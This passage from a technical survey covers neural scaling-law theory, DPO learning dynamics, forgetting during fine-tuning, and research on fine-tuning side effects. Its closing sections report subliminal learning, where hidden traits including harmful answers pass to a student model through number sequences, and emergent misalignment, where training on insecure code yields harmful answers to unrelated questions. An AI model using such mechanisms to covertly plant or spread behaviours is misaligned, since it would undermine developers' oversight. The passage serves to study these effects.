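When a network learns features, the eigenvalues at the start of training no longer determine the exponent. This matters for language because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Training data cannot include enough examples of each long context for a method with fixed features, but a deep network may learn features that apply to many contexts.

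### An exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two properties of the text, without having to list skills or eigenvectors. This makes their work a step towards the theory of data that Simon and colleagues consider necessary.

One property is how fast the correlation between tokens falls with distance. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues take the probability that the second appears n positions after the first and subtract the probability expected if the two were independent. These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at distance n. They assume this value falls like n^(−β).

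The other property is how much a longer context helps. Let H(n) be the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach with that context. They assume that the gap between H(n) and its limit H(∞) shrinks as n^(−γ). The derivation then has four steps.

1. Correlations estimated from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D.
2. A correlation at distance n stands out from these errors only if n^(−β) is larger than about 1/√D, which requires D to be at least proportional to n^(2β).
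3. With D tokens, a model can therefore use context only up to a horizon n*, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
4. A model that uses this context perfectly has a loss of H(n*). Its excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), and so to D^(−γ/(2β)).

For β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, the exponent is 0.185. Ten times the data makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by about 35 per cent. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times the data.

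The fourth step assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within its horizon. If the errors within the horizon shrink only as D^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be small for kernel methods and shallow networks because there are so many possible contexts. The data determine β and γ, but the overall exponent equals γ/(2β) only if the network learns fast enough for δ to be at least that large.

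Correlations between tokens may follow a power law because text is structured like a tree, with words forming phrases, phrases forming sentences and sentences forming paragraphs. Kühn and Rosenow (2026) explain in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* that correlations which fall exponentially with distance along the tree fall as a power law with distance in the text. In a tree where each branch splits in two, doubling the distance between tokens adds one level to the path between them. If each additional level multiplies the correlation by 0.54, the correlation falls like n^(−0.88), where n is the distance between the tokens in the text.

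### Predicted and measured exponents

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories and WikiText. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each dataset, tuning the training settings for each amount. The table compares the predicted exponents with those fitted to the loss curves, with standard errors for the predictions and 95 per cent intervals for the fitted values.

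| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

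The match is close, although the TinyStories exponent drifts down as the fit includes more data. Some drift is expected when the horizon approaches the models' maximum context length.

A more detailed test compares the loss curves for different context lengths n. The theory predicts that dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ makes these curves coincide. On both datasets, the rescaled curves for the GPT-2-style models roughly coincided. For contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories, the loss also approached its limit faster than D^(−0.185), as the assumption about δ requires.

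The results for LLaMA-style models are less clear. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted them only for TinyStories and gave no separate measured exponent, but they found the loss curve compatible with a data exponent of 0.185. However, the curves for different context lengths coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25. They do not explain this discrepancy.

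The formula has no constant that researchers can adjust to fit the loss curve, but they need at least one well-trained model to estimate one of its inputs, γ. Counting can't determine H(n) for long contexts, because most appear only once, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of transformers trained on the most data. Other architectures and a method based on matching stretches of text gave consistent results, which supports treating γ as a property of the text.

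The fits also involve choices about which data to use. WikiText's correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at long distances, and the reported β comes from distances up to 32 tokens. The central estimate of WikiText's γ uses only three context lengths.

Both γ and the measured data exponent come from straight-line fits on logarithmic plots, which leave out the irreducible loss. Leaving it out flattens both lines by about the same factor where they cover the same range of losses, so the two can still be compared fairly. But the true exponents of the excess loss could be higher than 0.185 and 0.141. This may be one reason Barkeshli and colleagues, who include the irreducible loss, found data exponents of 0.36 to 0.51 on web text.

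### A power law without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need any power-law structure. They drew a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, and generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a node to a random neighbour. In these sequences, the nodes appear about equally often, the next node depends only on the current one, and correlations fall exponentially with distance.

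Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still followed power laws, with an exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. The best exponential curve had about 24 times the mean squared error of the power law for data, and about seven times for parameters.

Simple counting already produces a power law in this setting. Estimating a probability p from D observations gives a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/D). Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of this error, so the excess loss falls as 1/D, a power law with exponent 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

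The experiment refutes the claim that a power law in the loss requires power laws in the data, but it does not contradict the formula γ/(2β). In a random walk, the current node contains all the information useful for predicting the next one, so a longer horizon cannot reduce the loss. The only remaining error comes from how well the model uses the context it already has, which the exponent δ describes. The loss could therefore follow a power law for different reasons on random walks and on natural text.

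Barkeshli and colleagues then moved gradually from simple sequences towards real text, generating data from word-pair frequencies and from small transformers trained on web text. The table gives the exponents for two-layer transformers trained under similar conditions.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
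| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results are harder to reconcile with the horizon theory. Word pairs contain no long-range dependence, yet their data exponent is only moderately higher than that of real text. If the growing horizon controlled the loss, one might expect a larger difference. However, the models trained on each token only once, so runs with less data also took fewer steps. The experiment therefore does not isolate the data-limited case that Cagnetta and colleagues studied, where neither model size nor computation limits the loss.

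The exponents also depended on how the models were trained. With a longer context, larger batches and standard initialisation instead of μP, the parameter exponent on web text was 0.35 and the data exponent was 0.51. Neither the frequency model nor the horizon theory explicitly includes the optimiser. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that using the best possible optimiser for each model size might even remove the power law in parameters, because small models often fail to learn functions they could represent.

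### From a few sentences to long documents

In the tests by Cagnetta and colleagues, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Large language models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of more than 100,000, so the formula would have to hold over a far wider range to apply to them. The formula also does not cover how to divide a limited amount of computation between parameters and data, which developers usually have to do.

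Measurements with existing models partly support the assumption about entropy at longer range. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) found that prediction kept improving as the context doubled twelve times. In books, the information shared by two adjacent stretches of text grew as a power of their length, with an exponent of 0.60 to 0.66. If H(n) follows a power law, this exponent equals 1 − γ, so γ would be 0.34 to 0.40. But *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports that the losses of Qwen and Llama models at first seemed to fall faster than a power law as the context grew.

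No independent test of the formula γ/(2β) seems to have appeared yet. The closest large experiment is in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It followed the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. The loss on a token typically stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and then levelled off. The times of these drops approximately followed a power law. Combining these times with one average drop shape reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell.

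Tokens that needed more context were learned later, even when they needed more than 256 tokens of it. The horizon theory predicts this order, though Wang and colleagues did not measure β or test the exponent. Rare tokens were also learned later, as the frequency model predicts, so the results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

The learning times also come from curves fitted after training, so they describe how the average loss arises but do not predict its exponent. Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence that learning times matter. They changed the training data to give more weight to samples with many tokens that a reference model had learned in a chosen interval of training, and the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

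In a separate test on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, the average loss fell almost linearly instead of following a power law. Together with the random walk results, this shows that data without power laws can produce either kind of curve, depending on what the model has to learn.

### Average loss and single abilities

A scaling law for the average loss does not predict when a model will acquire a particular ability. In the frequency model with α = 0.5, only about one example in 2.6 million needs skill 10,000. Learning that skill can take the model from failure to success on a task, but the change in average loss is far too small to see. Swapping the frequencies of two skills would change which one the model learns first without changing the loss curve.

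Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often that ability helps predict the training text. This would be difficult for abilities that combine several skills, since such an ability may appear only when the model has learned the rarest of those skills. In the Pythia experiments, predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that even predicting one token often takes more than one skill. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying process may be smooth, with no separate skills.

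The way researchers score a task can also create a jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model must get all of them right, and errors at different steps are independent. If accuracy on each step rises gradually from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of problems solved rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Forecasting that score from the average loss requires knowing how the loss relates to accuracy on these particular steps, which cannot be inferred from the scaling exponent.

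## Preference training: what one gradient step does to other answers

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset pairs prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer. In preference training, each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The model could also give many answers that aren't in the dataset. The same weights produce all of its answers, so every training step changes the probabilities of these other answers too.

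Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular form of preference training, minimises the loss

−ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities under a fixed reference model, usually the model before preference training, and β is a positive constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, measured from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 if the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 10 and that of the rejected answer falls by 10. It falls to the same value if the two log-probabilities fall by 5 and 25 respectively. The loss can therefore improve while the model becomes less likely to give the preferred answer, and researchers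 have often seen this in long DPO runs.

### Three factors in one step

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland worked out how one step of training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the result as

Δ(xₒ) = −η·A(xₒ)·K(xₒ, xᵤ)·G(xᵤ, yᵤ) + O(η²).

The model trains on input xᵤ with correct answer yᵤ, and Δ(xₒ) lists the resulting change in the log-probability of every possible answer to another input, xₒ. The last term is an error proportional to the square of the learning rate.

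The formula follows from the chain rule. The network gives each answer a score z, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores on xᵤ, a gradient step changes the weights by −η∇z(xᵤ)ᵀG. This changes the scores on xₒ by −ηKG, where K = ∇z(xₒ)∇z(xᵤ)ᵀ. Multiplying by A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

G is the error signal. For the cross-entropy loss, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, G is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). G shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer.

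K is the neural tangent kernel. It has an entry for every pair of answers, which measures how similarly the network treats the two as inputs. In Ren's experiment on handwritten digits, a gradient step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to label an image of a 9 as a 4, but hardly affected its predictions for a 0.

A depends on the model's current prediction for xₒ. It takes the change in each score and subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if its score change is above this average.

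A language model's answer consists of many tokens. In supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the dataset's answer, so each position acts as a separate classification problem. The formula adds up the effects of all positions in the training answer. For DPO, the preferred and rejected answers contribute with opposite signs, and both contributions are multiplied by β(1 − a), where a is the value of σ in the loss. In the example with β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.05 to 0.012 as the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, so pairs that the model already separates well have less effect.

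### The squeezing effect

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and that training lowers the probability of the third. Suppose also that only the network's last layer trains, which keeps K simple, and that the learning rate makes ηK the identity matrix. The error signal for the third answer is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). Training against that answer reverses the sign of the step, so the three scores change by +0.7, +0.2 and −0.9.

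Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change then gives 1.41, 0.24 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 1.69, gives new probabilities of 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. Nothing penalised the second answer, and its score rose, but it lost more than a quarter of its probability because the first answer's score rose more.

Ren calls this the squeezing effect. With fixed features, the penalised answer always becomes less likely, and the most likely of the others always becomes more likely. The formula also shows that, for small steps, each of the remaining answers loses probability if its probability is below Σp² − q, where Σp² is the sum of all the squared probabilities and q is the penalised answer's probability. In the example, this threshold is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44. The threshold is higher when the model is more confident overall and when the penalised answer is less likely.

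The table compares three unit steps from the same starting point.

| Step | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lower the third | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Lower the first | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Raise the second and lower the third | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Lowering the first answer's probability makes both of the others more likely, so penalising an answer that the model often gives does not make the alternatives less likely. Standard DPO trains on answers collected in advance, which the model may rarely give, and training makes the rejected ones even rarer.

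In the last row, which imitates DPO, the second answer gains, and this seems to contradict the account above. When both answers follow the same context, the predicted probabilities appear in both error signals and cancel out. But long answers share a context only up to the first word where they differ. After that, the cancellation is incomplete, and the effects of many steps can accumulate.

Ren illustrated the accumulation with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the previous one. Training that only raised the probability of random sequences made its predictions flatter. When training also lowered the probability of other random sequences with equal strength, the predictions became concentrated on a few tokens, even though the random data provided no basis for favouring them.

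### Tests on language models

The main experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 500 million or 1.8 billion. Ren trained them on 5,000 examples from a preference dataset, either Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of answer, including rephrasings of the dataset's answers, answers to other prompts and random strings of words.

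During supervised fine-tuning, the trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrasings became more likely at first and then less likely, while random strings became less likely throughout. Ren's explanation for the rephrasings is that the strong error signal early in training also raises the probability of similar answers, but this effect fades as the model learns the trained answer, and they then lose probability because the total must still sum to one.

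For a given prompt, the correct answer to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely, even though it did not fit. The model was also learning to give that answer to the prompt it belonged to, and some of the increase carried over. Ren hypothesises that this could explain one type of hallucination, in which a model reuses a phrase from an unrelated context.

When DPO followed ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning, most of the tracked answers, even random strings that resembled neither answer, lost probability much faster than before at the same learning rate. To find out where the probability went, Ren recorded the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. The log-probability of this sequence of tokens rose consistently during DPO. The squeezing effect predicts this concentration, which one would not expect from the DPO loss alone. The concentration may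 also make a model more prone to repeating the same phrase.

Ren's remedy is to include the rejected answers in supervised fine-tuning before DPO begins. This makes them likely enough that DPO can lower their probability with less squeezing. In the experiments, other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the log-probability of the top-choice sequence dropped sharply when DPO started. The table shows the percentage of the time that two language models acting as judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model trained as usual.

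| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

The change made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, as the theory predicts. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagreed considerably and Ren reports no human ratings. Ren also warns that the method could be unsafe if the rejected answers contain harmful material.

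The model can also generate the answers it trains on, so that the penalised ones are not too unlikely. Ren notes that versions of DPO which do this often perform better. However, the problem can persist in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores groups of the model's own answers. Wenlong Deng, Ren and others found that penalising a wrong answer can also penalise correct steps within it. Removing the penalty from the tokens where it did the most harm improved average results on mathematics tests for several Qwen2.5 models.

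*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing more specifically to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. The factor 1 − a should remove the penalty on such answers, but the remaining penalty is often too large.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to curvature. In the earlier kernel example with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, reversing the sign of the gradient makes the errors grow like e^(λt). By t = 0.3, the error with eigenvalue 10 has grown 20-fold and the other by 3 per cent. The paper proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, which limits this growth by discouraging high curvature.

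### When the analysis can be trusted

The formula is accurate only for small steps. For the step against the third answer, it gives the right direction for each log-probability change but an inaccurate size. It predicts changes of 0.26, −0.24 and −1.34, while the exact changes are 0.17, −0.33 and −1.43. With a step a tenth as large, it predicts 0.026, −0.024 and −0.134, and the exact changes are 0.025, −0.025 and −0.135.

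Predicting the effect of many steps also requires K to change slowly. Ren assumes only that the ranking of the examples most affected by a given step stays roughly the same, which is a weaker condition than the constant K of lazy training. In the experiment on digits, the ranking was fairly stable after an irregular first 30 epochs or so, although the size of K still changed considerably. The derivation also assumes SGD, whereas developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam.

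Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the stronger assumption that fine-tuning is lazy, which they call kernel behaviour. For Adam, they replaced the usual kernel with

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)),

because Adam acts much like sign descent early in training with a small learning rate. They point to other work showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general, for example late in training with large batches.

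Across 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often showed kernel behaviour when a prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word. To classify a film review, for instance, the model might complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". Without a suitable prompt, the kernel predicted the answers poorly.

Malladi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which has already taught the model to fill in missing words, so it has little left to learn and the error signal is small from the start. This agrees with the general criterion for lazy training, in which a smaller initial error makes a model closer to linear. Their proof assumes that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve the task perfectly. Their experiments used models trained to fill in missing words, so they do not show that a chat model remains in the lazy regime during long preference training.

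The learning rate also matters. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had rotated the main directions of each model's internal activations further from where they were before fine-tuning.

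Rofin and colleagues describe the runs with low learning rates as lazy, although they did not measure the kernel. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that a linear description of fine-tuning works best when the learning rate is low and the task is close to what the model already does.

### Why longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model gained in pretraining, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Rofin and colleagues measured it as the loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of general ability. Among models fine-tuned to the same loss, those trained with a higher learning rate scored lower.

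The reason seems to be that large steps are less efficient. Over a single step, feature rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. A quadratic loss with curvature S behaves the same way. A step with learning rate η along a gradient of length g moves the weights by ηg and reduces the loss by ηg²(1 − ηS/2). With S = 100, raising η from 0.002 to 0.01 moves the weights five times as far but reduces the loss only 2.8 times as much. The factor in brackets depends on ηS, so starting at a point with higher curvature also makes steps less efficient.

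This could explain a result that Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 and called catastrophic overtraining. They compared earlier and later checkpoints from the same pretraining run and found that the later one was better before fine-tuning but could be worse afterwards. They attributed this to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights, but did not establish why that sensitivity grows.

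Rofin and colleagues suspected that the decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining was the cause. Sharpness tends to rise towards a limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower learning rate raises that limit. Cai and colleagues saw language models sharpen somewhat after a cut in the learning rate.

Computing the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a large model is impractical, so Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered probability distributions. Random noise shifts the weights in many directions at once, so the result reflects overall curvature more than curvature in the sharpest direction. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, however, it closely followed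 the largest eigenvalue throughout pretraining.

By this measure, sharpness rose during the pretraining of all five language models examined. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, used the constant-then-decay schedule. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps each. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. For SmolLM3, forgetting and the rotation of features both increased suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. This is evidence that the amount of pretraining text alone does not explain the forgetting, because SmolLM3 had already trained on a great deal of text at a constant learning rate without a comparable increase.

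A direct test did not show that learning-rate decay causes the change in sharpness. Starting from a late SmolLM3 checkpoint, Rofin and colleagues continued pretraining for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness changed similarly in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training data affected the result. The evidence linking decay to sharpness in these models is therefore correlational, and other changes late in pretraining, such as a new data mixture, could contribute.

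The advice to fine-tune with the lowest learning rate that still gives good results on the new task has better support, because Rofin and colleagues varied that rate directly. They did so mostly on models with one to three billion parameters, and they matched runs by training loss instead of performance on new prompts. They also suggest shortening or omitting the learning-rate decay in pretraining, and they cite two other 2026 papers that found benefits from less decay or lower sharpness. But the decay also produces the sharp drop in loss at the end of pretraining, so a developer may have to accept a slightly worse model before fine-tuning to get a better one afterwards.

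## Fine-tuning that changes more than it was meant to

Fine-tuning can add unintended behaviour as well as damage existing abilities. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. The same year, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Optimisation theory provides a short proof that bears on subliminal learning, but for emergent misalignment it provides only an argument based on measurements of finished models.

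### A preference passed on through numbers

The teacher and the student start as copies of the same model. The teacher receives a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats", and continues lists of three-digit numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this procedure and discarded every answer that was badly formatted or contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining examples without the system prompt, then asked the student in 50 different ways what its favourite animal was.

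In the original experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the student named the owl in 12 per cent of its answers before training and in over 60 per cent afterwards. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each trait.

| Trait of the teacher | Before training | After training |
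|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1 | 30.7 |
| Prefers cats | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| Prefers whales | 0.6 | 48.1 |
| Gives harmful answers | 0.0 | 29.5 |

The animal results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points for whales. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the preference for owls rose noticeably, from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent.

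If the numbers carried a hidden meaning that any model could learn, they should also affect models other than the one that wrote them. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models, each of which wrote 40,000 sequences as an owl-loving teacher. For each teacher and student, they used the student's own probabilities to find the 10,000 sequences whose likelihood the owl prompt raised most relative to neutral prompts, then trained the student on those. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the owl.

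| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

All the students learned to predict the numbers well, so poor training does not explain the failure across models. The signal also seems to depend on the order of the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites the finding by Cloud and colleagues that shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the signal.

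### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why the two models must match. Suppose both start with parameters θ₀ and the teacher then moves to θ₀ + Δ. For some input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its gradient is −JᵀJΔ, and one step with learning rate η moves it by

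s = ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ·s = ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any input, whatever the outputs mean. If the student instead matches probabilities using cross-entropy loss, a matrix with no negative eigenvalues appears between Jᵀ and J, and the conclusion is the same.

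Suppose the teacher reached θ₀ + Δ by a small gradient step on some loss L_T, so that Δ = −α∇L_T. The student's step then changes L_T by about −(η/α)‖JΔ‖². To first order, the student either improves at the teacher's task or stays the same, even though it was never trained on that task.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its answer on the task is u + v, and its output on number prompts is u − 2v. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0). The teacher then moves to (0.1, 0.1), which raises its task answer by 0.2 and changes its number output by −0.1. A student that copies only the number output, with learning rate η = 0.5, moves to (−0.05, 0.1), which raises its task answer by 0.05.

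A student that starts at (−0.3, 0) has a number output of −0.3 and must raise it to match the teacher's −0.1. Its step is (0.1, −0.2), which lowers its task answer by 0.1. In a real network, a different starting point would also change J.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same squared form from the one-step decomposition used for preference training. In their version, the kernel connects the outputs the student copies with the outputs it is tested on.

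### How much the theorem explains

The theorem gives the sign of an inner product, but the product can be zero. If the number output in the toy model were u − v, the teacher's move would not change that output, and the student would learn nothing.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found nearly the same result in ordinary image classifiers. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for handwritten digits. A fully connected network with four hidden units passed on about 41 per cent of the confusion. Two convolutional networks passed on practically none, although teacher and student again started from the same weights.

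The proof also covers only one small step. Later steps start from new weights, where J is different and the squared form is no longer exact. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports on a whole training run on MNIST. The networks had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher trained on the digits, and the student learned to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then classified 55 per cent of real test digits correctly, where chance is 10 per cent.

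Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient that the student followed with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78 per cent of steps, but the average cosine of the angle between them was only 0.0075, so they were almost perpendicular. When they removed the component that helped classification from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but it copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that a very weak alignment causes the transfer by accumulating over many steps.

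Zhang and Chen found that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point. They attribute the fall to the failure of the linear approximation.

In language models, the signal also builds up slowly. Liu and colleagues scored each number sequence by the log-ratio of its probability under the teacher's prompt to its probability under neutral prompts. Averaged over the teacher's own answers, this score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it cannot be negative. For single examples, the score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the student's movement towards the trait in one step. Over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85, though part of the increase comes from averaging, because the 200-step figures compare ten groups of examples.

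In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for why tens of thousands of examples are needed. They steered the teacher with a known vector and measured how much of it the student recovered. At the start, the student's gradient aligned poorly with this vector. The student then recovered the steep directions before the flat ones, much as kernel training fits the components with large eigenvalues first. New answers to the same prompts helped as much as new prompts did.

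### Optimisers, adapters and the choice of trait

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent. If the student in the toy model used sign descent, it would move by (−η, η), and its task answer would not change. With a slightly different teacher, sign descent could even move the student away from the teacher's change. The proof therefore does not cover Adam, which most language-model experiments use.

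In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning worked with Adam, but that plain SGD reached a similar training loss without passing on the trait. This is the reverse of what the theorem might suggest. They traced the difference to a few parameters with very large gradients, which dominate the steps of SGD but not those of Adam. They mention other work in which carefully tuned SGD did pass on the trait, but they could not reproduce that result.

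These experiments used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weight matrices and adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in three models when they trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. With Qwen and a teacher that preferred wolves, the student named the wolf in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512, compared with 9 per cent before training.

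The prompt mattered even more. When Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it named the wolf in 98 per cent of answers with that prompt, but in only 1 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. The evidence for fragility is strong, but the effect can still matter because many developers use LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the original GPT results depend on LoRA.

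Another gap in the explanation is that the teacher in the owl experiment usually has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so there is no literal Δ. Blank and colleagues fill this gap by showing that the prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. Adding it is equivalent to changing a set of bias parameters. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. The student had learned a similar vector, and undoing its change along that vector removed more than half of the preference.

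The steering vector also helps predict which traits a student will acquire. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added each animal's vector to the untrained model and measured how often it then named that animal. This frequency correlated at 0.75 with the preference of students trained on numbers. Four vectors (for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had no effect on the untrained model, and the students did not acquire those preferences either. Researchers can make these predictions before training the student, but only for traits they already have in mind.

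### From insecure code to harmful advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that openly showed only one kind of bad behaviour. The data consisted of 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent.

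*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The effect therefore depends on both the insecure code and the context in which the model learns to write it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The researchers produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

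### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

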